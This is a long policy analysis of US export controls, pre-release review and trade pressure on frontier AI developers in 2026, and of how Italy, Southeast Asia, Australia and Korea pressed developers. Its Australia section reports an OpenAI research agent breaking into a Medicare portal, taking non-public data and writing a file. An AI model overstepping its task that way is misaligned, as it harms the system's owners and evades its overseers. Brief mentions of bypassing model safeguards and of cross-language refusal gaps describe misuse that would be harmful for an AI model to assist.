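In 2026, the US government did three things that can weaken other governments' influence over American developers: it decided who could buy the developers' models, examined new models before anyone else, and threatened trade penalties against countries whose rules it disliked.

### The June export order

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to keep the public from using its hacking abilities. Within days, Amazon told US officials that users could get around the safeguards. The administration thought Anthropic did not take the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to Christakis' *The Anthropic episode*, officials reportedly first asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, and the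 process ended in a ninety-minute ultimatum.

The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use the Mythos or Fable models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available.

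Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen Fable find this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

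Lutnick relaxed the order in stages.

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | No export controls, but Anthropic still chose who could use it | Everyone |

In *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) reports that some early testers kept Mythos Preview, the version that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. The two firms named, Dragos and Cisco, are American. Constantin counts ENISA among those cut off, though the agency probably had only an offer of access at that point.

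To get the controls lifted, Anthropic had to promise to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to US officials, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

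### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that they need a licence for a particular export. It has regularly used them to restrict chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found that this type of letter was not new, but called the Anthropic directive's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

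Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers the letter relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when a product might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used either power to require a licence for all foreigners regardless of country.

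It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export at all. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer never receives the software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended before any court is known to have ruled on them, so the department could try similar controls again.

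### Europe's response

The European Commission responded mostly with public statements. Two days after the order, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that officials were studying the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She could not use the AI Act to respond more strongly, because it doesn't let the Commission make a company supply a model.

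Other European politicians were angrier. Several called the order a "kill switch" that Washington could use against Europe whenever it liked. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a leader of the French left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S."

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks this reading of the order is wrong. American customers lost the models too, and officials had first asked for a withdrawal that would have applied to everyone. Christakis argues that the order singled out foreigners because export law does. The government had no equally quick way to stop Americans from using an American model. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, not recalling products.

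This is convincing for 12 June but less so for 26 June. By then officials could choose who got Mythos 5 back, and they put American organisations first, though not necessarily out of hostility to Europe. A hospital in Lyon had to wait while approved operators of American infrastructure had the model again.

### Why threats to close a market lose force

The threat of losing European customers is weaker if a developer might lose them anyway because of a decision in Washington.

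In the invented example, a developer earns 1,100 a year in Europe and would spend 1,050 following the EU's rule on training data, so it stays and complies. But if it sees a 10% chance that Washington will block its European sales for the whole year, its expected European earnings fall to 990, and it does better to leave. A chance of about 5% would be enough to make it leave. The rule requiring training against misuse costs only 150, so the same risk would hardly affect whether the developer complies. Uncertainty about whether Washington will block sales therefore mostly weakens the EU's ability to impose its most demanding rules.

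Fines don't lose force in the same way, because the maximum depends on worldwide turnover. But a ban also becomes more awkward for officials to threaten. In June the Commission was complaining that Europeans had lost two models, so it would have had trouble threatening to remove another.

So far this argument rests mainly on incentives. No public evidence shows that a developer has complied less with EU rules since June, and a single order that lasted under three weeks gives little reason to expect long interruptions. Supply controls also harm the country that uses them. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

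### The first look at new models

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to share information about software flaws and fixes. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the order provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has become dangerous, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

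A "voluntary" government request soon delayed OpenAI's planned open launch of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

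The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this amounts to licensing. Officials decide which standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Organisations with different politics agree. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited its launch.

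The main argument against calling this licensing is that a true licensing system needs a law. Just Security expected courts to block any compulsory scheme that lacked one. But a court can block a scheme only if somebody sues, and a developer that expects approval in two weeks has little reason to start a lawsuit that could take years. "Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened in June and July. It is harder to say whether the term still fits, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and has refused to publish it.

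Because of this secrecy, a regulator in Brussels can't tell what US agencies tested, what they asked a developer to change or why they approved a release. The US review can also delay foreign testers, as it did with AISI in September. US officials can ask for changes before launch, when they are easiest to make, but the AI Act doesn't guarantee European officials that chance.

### Tariff threats and actual tariffs

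Most of the trade pressure concerned EU laws other than the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates competition among the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. These laws affect American companies, including some that also develop frontier AI, such as Google and Meta.

Washington's usual threat was an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to tax imports from countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. Trump threatened one in September 2025, a day after the European Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion in a competition case (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December the Office of the US Trade Representative raised the possibility of fees or restrictions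 on European service companies and named several that had done well in the American market, including SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). PBS reported that in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on European goods if countries there taxed digital services.

The next dispute began on 23 July, when the Commission fined Google nearly $1 billion under the DMA. US lawmakers had just asked Trump to investigate the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026)). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, responded the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). Trump then promised a Section 301 investigation and said the EU would pay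 "a very big price" (Axios' *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat* (2026)). Such an investigation would take months, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, and the administration does not appear to have opened it by early December.

The United States gave other official reasons for the tariffs it did impose or formally propose. New duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, began that same week, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says they were officially meant to act against goods made with forced labour. They replaced temporary import taxes that Trump had introduced after the Supreme Court struck down his largest tariffs. In November USTR (2026) announced findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according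 to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

The November proposal looks more like an attempt to keep existing tariffs in place on a firmer legal basis than an attempt to punish the EU for fining Google, because its 15% rate is also the cap on most tariffs in the trade deal that the EU finalized in May. The official ground doesn't prove the motive, however, since a government could use a tariff on manufacturing to gain leverage over digital rules.

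In December 2025 the State Department punished five people over digital rules by barring them from entering the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

The threats did not stop the Commission from enforcing these laws. It fined Elon Musk's X €120 million in December 2025, three months after Trump's first Section 301 threat, and fined Google again in July 2026. But the Americans did get talks. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer saying in April that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". The Commission may also have dropped or reduced other fines because of the pressure, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

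### Did pressure change the AI Act?

The best test of Washington's influence is the AI Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. But the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned.

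American pressure was probably not the main cause of the delay, since the delay did not help the large American developers most. They gained something, because they also sell products that employers and hospitals use, but the rules that apply specifically to them, including the threat of fines, were not delayed. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems that a developer builds on its own model, which Washington is unlikely to have asked for.

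European industry had a stronger interest in the high-risk rules, the part that changed. Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices, and the many firms that use AI in recruitment or lending, would have had to comply with them. The heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in the summer of 2025. The Commission proposed the postponement that November, and the companies got a delay of 12 to 16 months.

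They also had a practical argument, because the European standards bodies were well behind schedule on the technical standards for high-risk AI. Makers of hiring software, for example, would have faced legal duties before there was an agreed way to show compliance. Developers of general-purpose models could not make this complaint, because their code of practice had been ready since July 2025.

The code's existence makes the test less conclusive, though, because the Commission had no technical excuse for postponing the duties on general-purpose models. It might have resisted American pressure there simply because giving in would have been too obvious. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, since Vance's attack on European AI rules and Trump's first Section 301 threat both came before the Commission's proposal.

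Late standards and European lobbying still explain the delay better than American pressure does, and they probably would have caused it on their own. American pressure may matter more in decisions that don't change the law, such as whether to open an investigation or how large a fine to impose. The New York Times found that Commission leaders were hesitating over firmer regulation, partly for geopolitical reasons, which is some evidence for this.

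### Would European models help?

American restrictions could push Europe towards its own suppliers and so reduce Washington's power over time. Virkkunen responded to the June order by calling for quick adoption of measures to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology. In France, politicians from the far right to the far left agreed, and Jordan Bardella, the leader of the National Rally, urged support for Mistral.

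A European model can be useful without being the best in the world. If a bank can switch to Mistral for three weeks, an American order that cuts off its usual model is an inconvenience rather than an emergency. A replacement would also make the Commission's threats more believable, because officials could ban an American model without leaving European users with nothing. Spending on European AI could therefore strengthen the AI Act more than a new legal power would.

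But a replacement that works for office tasks may not be good enough for security teams, who need to find flaws before attackers do. Mistral's latest model is well behind Anthropic's on coding. Christakis calls the idea that Europe is better off without the American models "counterproductive" as immediate advice on cyber-defence. The Decoder reported that European experts saw the order as a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do. It also reported that Europe lacks leading AI companies, large data centres and enough power generation.

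Washington can also put pressure on Mistral. The company relies on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government already restricts, and its US sales are vulnerable because USTR has listed it as a possible target. Europeans could also download an open-weight Chinese model, which nobody can switch off remotely. That would be the cheapest safeguard against a cutoff, but it would leave them dependent on Chinese developers for improvements.

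### When American oversight serves others

Foreign governments can also benefit when Washington intervenes. In June the US government got a model it considered unsafe withdrawn worldwide within hours, which no European regulator could have done. Christakis points out that this follows the safety logic Europe has long promoted, even if the process was secretive and the allies had no warning. Some of what Anthropic promised in return, such as dealing with security risks early, would protect customers everywhere.

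Other governments can't rely on this protection, because they have no say in what it covers. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the talks with Anthropic aimed to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Those interests include stopping Chinese hackers, which most of Europe would welcome, but they don't necessarily include preventing a model from manipulating voters in Poland. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to US officials, who need not tell anyone else. The June order also kept a strong defensive tool from allied security teams, and it did not address misuse of the same model by American criminals.

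A US law could be more useful to other countries than the present arrangement if it required agencies to publish their reasons for restricting a model, because European and British officials could then at least learn what the Americans had found. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

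## What smaller states have achieved, alone and together

A single country has much less to bargain with than the EU. In the invented example, the EU market was worth 1,000 a year to a developer. Australia's economy is roughly a tenth the size of the EU's, so its market would be worth about 100, and a developer would leave rather than accept a rule that cost it 150. But if the developer already follows that rule to sell in Europe, following it in Australia too costs almost nothing extra. Small states should therefore do best when they ask for something that is cheap for developers to provide, or for something a larger market has already obtained.

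### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy.

The Garante then set conditions for lifting the order. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) gave OpenAI until 30 April to explain how it used people's data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and establish a legal basis for training on personal data.

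ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI said people could now read a fuller privacy policy before registering, ask it to erase inaccurate information about them, and fill in a form to keep their chats out of the training data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also lists an age check, though the Garante later fined OpenAI partly for lacking an adequate one.

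The Garante's order to OpenAI is one of the clearest cases of a government changing a developer's product. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months before the order. It made changes within a month of the order, and they closely matched the Garante's demands.

Most of the changes covered Europe rather than Italy alone. The form for opting out of training was for all European users. According to the Garante's statement, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), some of the new information also went to users outside Europe. In the same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training. OpenAI didn't attribute the setting to Italy and may have planned it anyway.

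In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided to fine OpenAI €15 million and make it run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land (2026) explains that under the GDPR, a company with a European headquarters answers mainly to the regulator in the country where that headquarters is located. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European headquarters in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the case belonged to Ireland. Other national authorities had already sent their files there. By March 2026, none of those authorities had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

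The Garante was therefore most powerful at the start, when OpenAI had no European headquarters and wanted its Italian users back. OpenAI had changed its product to end the 2023 order rather than to avoid a fine, so the annulment gave it no reason to undo those changes. But the annulment left open the hardest question, whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. Developers can't escape the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in the same way, because only the Commission enforces them.

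Ireland has had some success in changing how companies train AI models. In June 2024, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and some identifying details removed. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These cases are better evidence of the EU's power than of Ireland's, since the regulator was acting for the whole EU. They also concerned data that a company could leave out while training on everything else.

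### Grok and the sexualised images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the images publicly, and some showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. The three governments wanted xAI to stop Grok from making such images at all. Malaysian officials objected that X relied on users to report the images after they appeared. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later.

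xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which did not satisfy the governments. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. It also promised to block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. The first measure was worldwide and the second varied by country, so people in countries with weaker laws got less protection. Both were restrictions on the product, and neither required xAI to train a new model.

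All three Asian governments had lifted their blocks by early February, after assurances from X. But Reuters reporters who tested Grok around that time could still get sexualised images of people, even after telling the chatbot that the people had not consented.

It is unclear how much the three blocks contributed to the change. xAI was under pressure from many governments at once, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the same day that X announced its new restrictions. A company can ignore one small market more easily than a scandal that has reached its home state. But the three governments needed only a few days to block the chatbot. Ofcom had opened its formal investigation just two days before X announced the restrictions, and the European Commission had not yet opened one.

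### Australia and the Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research Australia's spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it retrieved non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI and the government found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

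The Australian government learned of this about three months later. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes the two delays at OpenAI, and the parliamentary documents show a third within the government.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI discovered it | 54 days |
| From the discovery until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 30 days |
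| From the email until the prime minister's office heard of it | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. They then needed several days to confirm that the flaw was real.

A rule like the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting such breaches would have brought the news 25 days sooner. But only better monitoring inside the company could have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done.

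Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. On 10 November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and binding standards for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks and report incidents rapidly. White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that they would have to accept outside evaluation and disclose their safety frameworks. Australia's AI Safety Institute would test the models.

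The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. One would make it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. This would fill a gap, because it isn't clear that the break-in violated any existing Australian law. Without such an offence, a prosecutor would struggle because nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in.

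The EU has required developers to report serious incidents since August 2025, so Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" is generous. But the Australian plan would explicitly cover security during development, and lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act applies there.

OpenAI apologised, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) it promised stronger safeguards and help with strengthening Australia's cyber defences. It also offered to work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents. The help with defences is for Australia alone, but safeguards on internal tests protect anyone whose systems an agent might otherwise attack.

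Australia probably did not cause OpenAI's main reform, a faster process for reporting incidents. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) shows that the company was already reworking its reporting by 5 September, after its agents' use of a wiki became public and several days before it emailed the Australians. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the announcement of the new process to 16 September. That was about a week before Australia made the Medicare breach public. The Australian government more plausibly prompted OpenAI's apology, detailed public account and offer of help.

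Whether any of this will last depends on a law the government plans to introduce in 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that until then, companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report. Reporting duties are a small burden for a developer, so OpenAI is unlikely to leave Australia over them, though a serious criminal penalty might worry it more.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

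South Korea became one of the first countries with a general law on AI when its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product or service uses generative AI and label some of its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations may also have to assess and manage risks throughout the model's life. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so it covers fewer models.

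A large foreign company with no office in Korea, for instance one with a worldwide turnover of a trillion won (about $700 million) or a million daily users in the country, must appoint a local representative. The representative deals with the authorities on the company's behalf, much as an authorised representative does under the EU's law. A developer can open a Korean office instead, which also gives the government a local contact.

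The Korean law draws heavily on the EU's AI Act. Its category of "high-impact" AI resembles the EU's high-risk systems, and both laws use training compute to identify the most advanced models. But Korean legislators also wanted to promote their own AI industry. They left out the EU's list of banned uses and set very low penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while a developer with a turnover of $1 billion could face an EU fine of up to $30 million, 1,500 times as much. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

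There is no documented case of a frontier developer changing how it trains or tests a model because of the Korean law. OpenAI opened its Seoul office in September 2025, before the law took effect, and Korea's many paying users are enough to explain that decision. The labelling duty is more likely to have an effect, but a company can easily add a label for Korean users only. The duties are permanent, so they could matter more later, particularly if legislators raise the fines.

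### Why some demands work better than others

Italy and the countries that blocked Grok got changes within weeks. In both cases, ordinary people could see the harm, and officials could check for themselves whether the company had fixed it. The company was also losing users every day and could meet the demands by changing a form, a notice or a filter.

Training and internal security are different in all these respects. The Australian government could not have complained about OpenAI's tests in June, because it didn't know they were happening. Even now it can't easily check whether the company has improved them. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would also have been an odd response, since the agent that broke into the portal was not a product Australians could use.

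These four cases suggest a pattern but can't establish it. They are well known partly because they made headlines, and companies may have quietly ignored similar demands from other governments. The Irish cases also show that a regulator can affect training if the data come from its own territory and the company can do without them. Canadian regulators concluded only in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected people's data without valid consent from the beginning, according to PPC Land. By then OpenAI had replaced the original models several times, so a finding about their training could do little to change them.

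A block works only if the company wants the market back. The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but its developer did not engage with the regulator's demands, and the block was still in place in March 2026. American developers have so far cared more about staying in Europe.

### The network of AI institutes

A small state acting alone has trouble influencing how developers train and secure their models, so several governments have tried to combine their expertise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya and the United States. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and Britain is coordinating it in 2026.

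The members have run several joint tests, mainly to learn how to test. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and compared their results. A later one covered ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its developer tested less. Another tested whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The first two exercises used models with public weights, which didn't require a developer's permission, so they are no evidence that the network can get access to an unreleased model.

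The network can't compel a developer or even its own members to do anything. The United States is a member, yet the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI. The network could still make its members' tests more useful. Christoph proposes that members agree on what an evaluation report must contain, such as the model version and the testers' level of access. Each government could then decide for itself whether the result was good enough.

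The network would gain more from members with legal powers. The AI Office already has the right to examine models, and Australia's institute would test them under the planned law. A company might then have to show its model to one member even if it refused the others. How much that member could share with the others would depend on its confidentiality rules, which the developer would certainly invoke.

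### A board, a pact and the G20

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney chaired that board for seven years before he became Canada's prime minister. It monitors risks to the financial system, coordinates national regulators and reviews whether its members have kept their commitments, but it cannot fine banks.

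A board for AI that worked the same way could collect incident reports from many countries and notice that several developers had the same problem, as OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did in July. It could also embarrass a government that failed to act, but it could not order OpenAI to change a test environment. Financial regulators give their board's recommendations force by writing them into national rules, but most countries have no comparable regulator for frontier AI. The three organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support the Canadian idea, according to Uuk.

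The EU has renewed its own attempt to get a global agreement on AI. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU sees an opportunity in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of discussing the subject with Congress. Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, since incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders.

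A treaty could in principle compel more than the other proposals, because governments that ratified it would have to put its terms into law. The United States would have to ratify it, since most frontier developers are based there. But the president negotiates treaties, and ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate. A Democratic majority in Congress could hold hearings and pass bills, but the president could veto the bills. Before 2029, the elections therefore improve the EU's prospects less than they might seem to.

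Britain has an earlier opportunity when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham promised at the United Nations to use the presidency to seek common safety standards (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The G20 has an advantage over the institutes' network because China is a member. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the British plan could produce a promise that each government then has to carry out at home.

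President Trump has argued that American developers should mostly police themselves, and several companies signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House in the autumn. But his administration has also delayed their releases when it saw a danger to national security, so it probably objects more to foreign control than to government control in general. The G20 might more easily agree on something that also helps the United States, such as a quick way for a company to warn a foreign government that its AI agent has broken into a public system. Australia's experience with an unread email suggests that such a channel would be useful.

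Middle powers could also act together without American consent by setting the same condition for access to their markets. In the invented example, a developer left the EU rather than exclude certain training data, because complying would have cost 1,050 and the market was worth 1,000. If Britain and Australia adopted the same rule, leaving all three markets would cost the developer 1,300, so complying would be cheaper. None of the proposals for a network, a board or a declaration includes such a joint condition. Governments would have to agree on the rule and keep to it when the US government offered one of them an exemption.

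### Power over the chip supply

Some middle powers control goods that frontier developers depend on. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese firms dominate several essential materials, such as the light-sensitive coatings for silicon wafers. Some people see this as stronger leverage than market access, because a developer can give up Dutch customers but can't train its next model without chips. Yet no government is known to have used this power to demand safer AI. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, but mainly to limit China's progress and under American pressure. The suppliers sell to chipmakers rather than to OpenAI or Anthropic, so cutting off supplies would punish the whole industry for one developer's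 conduct and cost the suppliers a lot of revenue. Machines already in use would keep working for some time, and customers would start looking for other suppliers. ASML's machines also contain American parts, so the US government could retaliate, and all three countries rely on the United States for their defence. Supply-chain power is therefore better suited to an extreme emergency than to getting a developer to report incidents sooner.

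## How far EU AI rules have travelled

A Brussels effect in AI would lead companies to follow EU rules where no law requires it, and legislatures outside the EU to adopt rules modelled on the AI Act. As of late 2026, there is some evidence of both, but much of it could have other explanations.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, conducted the largest study of companies. It used more than 100,000 data points about 2,973 companies and found that 47% of the firms citing the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the Foundation calls this a Brussels effect but judges it "not yet broad-based".

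Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) draws mainly on what companies publish. It used a language model to read annual reports, governance webpages and similar documents, and recorded an answer only where the text was explicit. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries. The sample favoured large companies and sectors where AI poses the greatest risks to workers.

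The 47% is a share of about 205 companies. Only 13% of the companies in the sample named a formal AI governance framework that they follow, and 53% of those named the AI Act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, which is 3% of the sample. At least 16% of the EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4% of companies based elsewhere. The 16% is a minimum because it is calculated from all 676 European companies outside Britain, and some of those are Swiss or Norwegian.

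Still, the Act is clearly the most cited framework among companies that cite any. Only 12% of them mention the framework written by NIST, the US standards agency, and 10% mention the international ISO/IEC standards. About 34 American companies cite the Act, more than from any other country outside the EU, although the US government has attacked European AI rules.

Citing a law is weak evidence of obeying it. The study recorded what companies write, and a company may mention the Act because its lawyers are preparing for it or because investors like to see it mentioned. Hajdari reports that the non-EU firms that cite the Act do better than EU companies on having an AI strategy, board oversight and openness about data. But companies that take governance seriously are more likely both to do these things and to mention the best-known AI law, so the Act may not be the cause.

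It is also unclear how many of these companies had a choice. Hajdari writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a company headquartered outside the EU can still be bound by it. An American firm that sells a hiring tool in Germany, for example, comes under the Act. Privacy Laws & Business distinguishes this reach, which is written into EU law, from cases where others choose to follow the EU's example. To find a de facto effect, one would need to know whether the firm also follows the Act when it sells the tool in Ohio.

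Very few of the 96 non-EU companies that cite the Act can be frontier developers. The sample includes mining companies, utilities and property firms. Nearly 40% of the 96, or about 38, are information technology companies, and most of those sell or use AI without training the largest models. The Foundation chose companies partly by market capitalisation, which would normally exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange at the time. Even if the sample included every leading American developer, they would make up only about half a dozen of the 96.

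### Traces in developers' own documents

Two smaller studies looked directly at companies that build models. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies still use the GDPR's vocabulary but show "only faint traces" of the AI Act. Only Mistral mentioned the Act explicitly, in a supplementary document. This comparison is rather unfair to the Act, because privacy policies are where the GDPR's effects should be easiest to find, while most of the Act's duties for developers concern documents for officials and business customers. Those duties had also begun only about three months before the study appeared.

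The Act's summaries of training content are better evidence that its rules have an effect abroad. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 published summaries and 20 models that appeared to lack one as the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. A developer can't easily confine a public document to Europe, so a novelist in Kenya can read the same summary as one in France. This effect is small, and it isn't due to the EU alone, because a Californian law has also required developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026.

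### Models that reached Europe late

A company that withholds a product from Europe, or alters it only there, does the opposite of what the Brussels effect predicts. The most systematic count comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Of the 375 large language models it examined, 11% (about 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% (about 26) for the UK, as Figueiredo (2026) reported.

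The GDPR was the main regulatory cause of the delays. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any models in the period it studied, though it warned that enforcement might do so later. Many models were also late in Britain, which kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. The number of late models differs by only about 15 between the two markets. This supports the view that the GDPR caused more delays than the AI Act, but some companies may have treated Britain and the EU as one region, so an EU rule could also have delayed a British launch.

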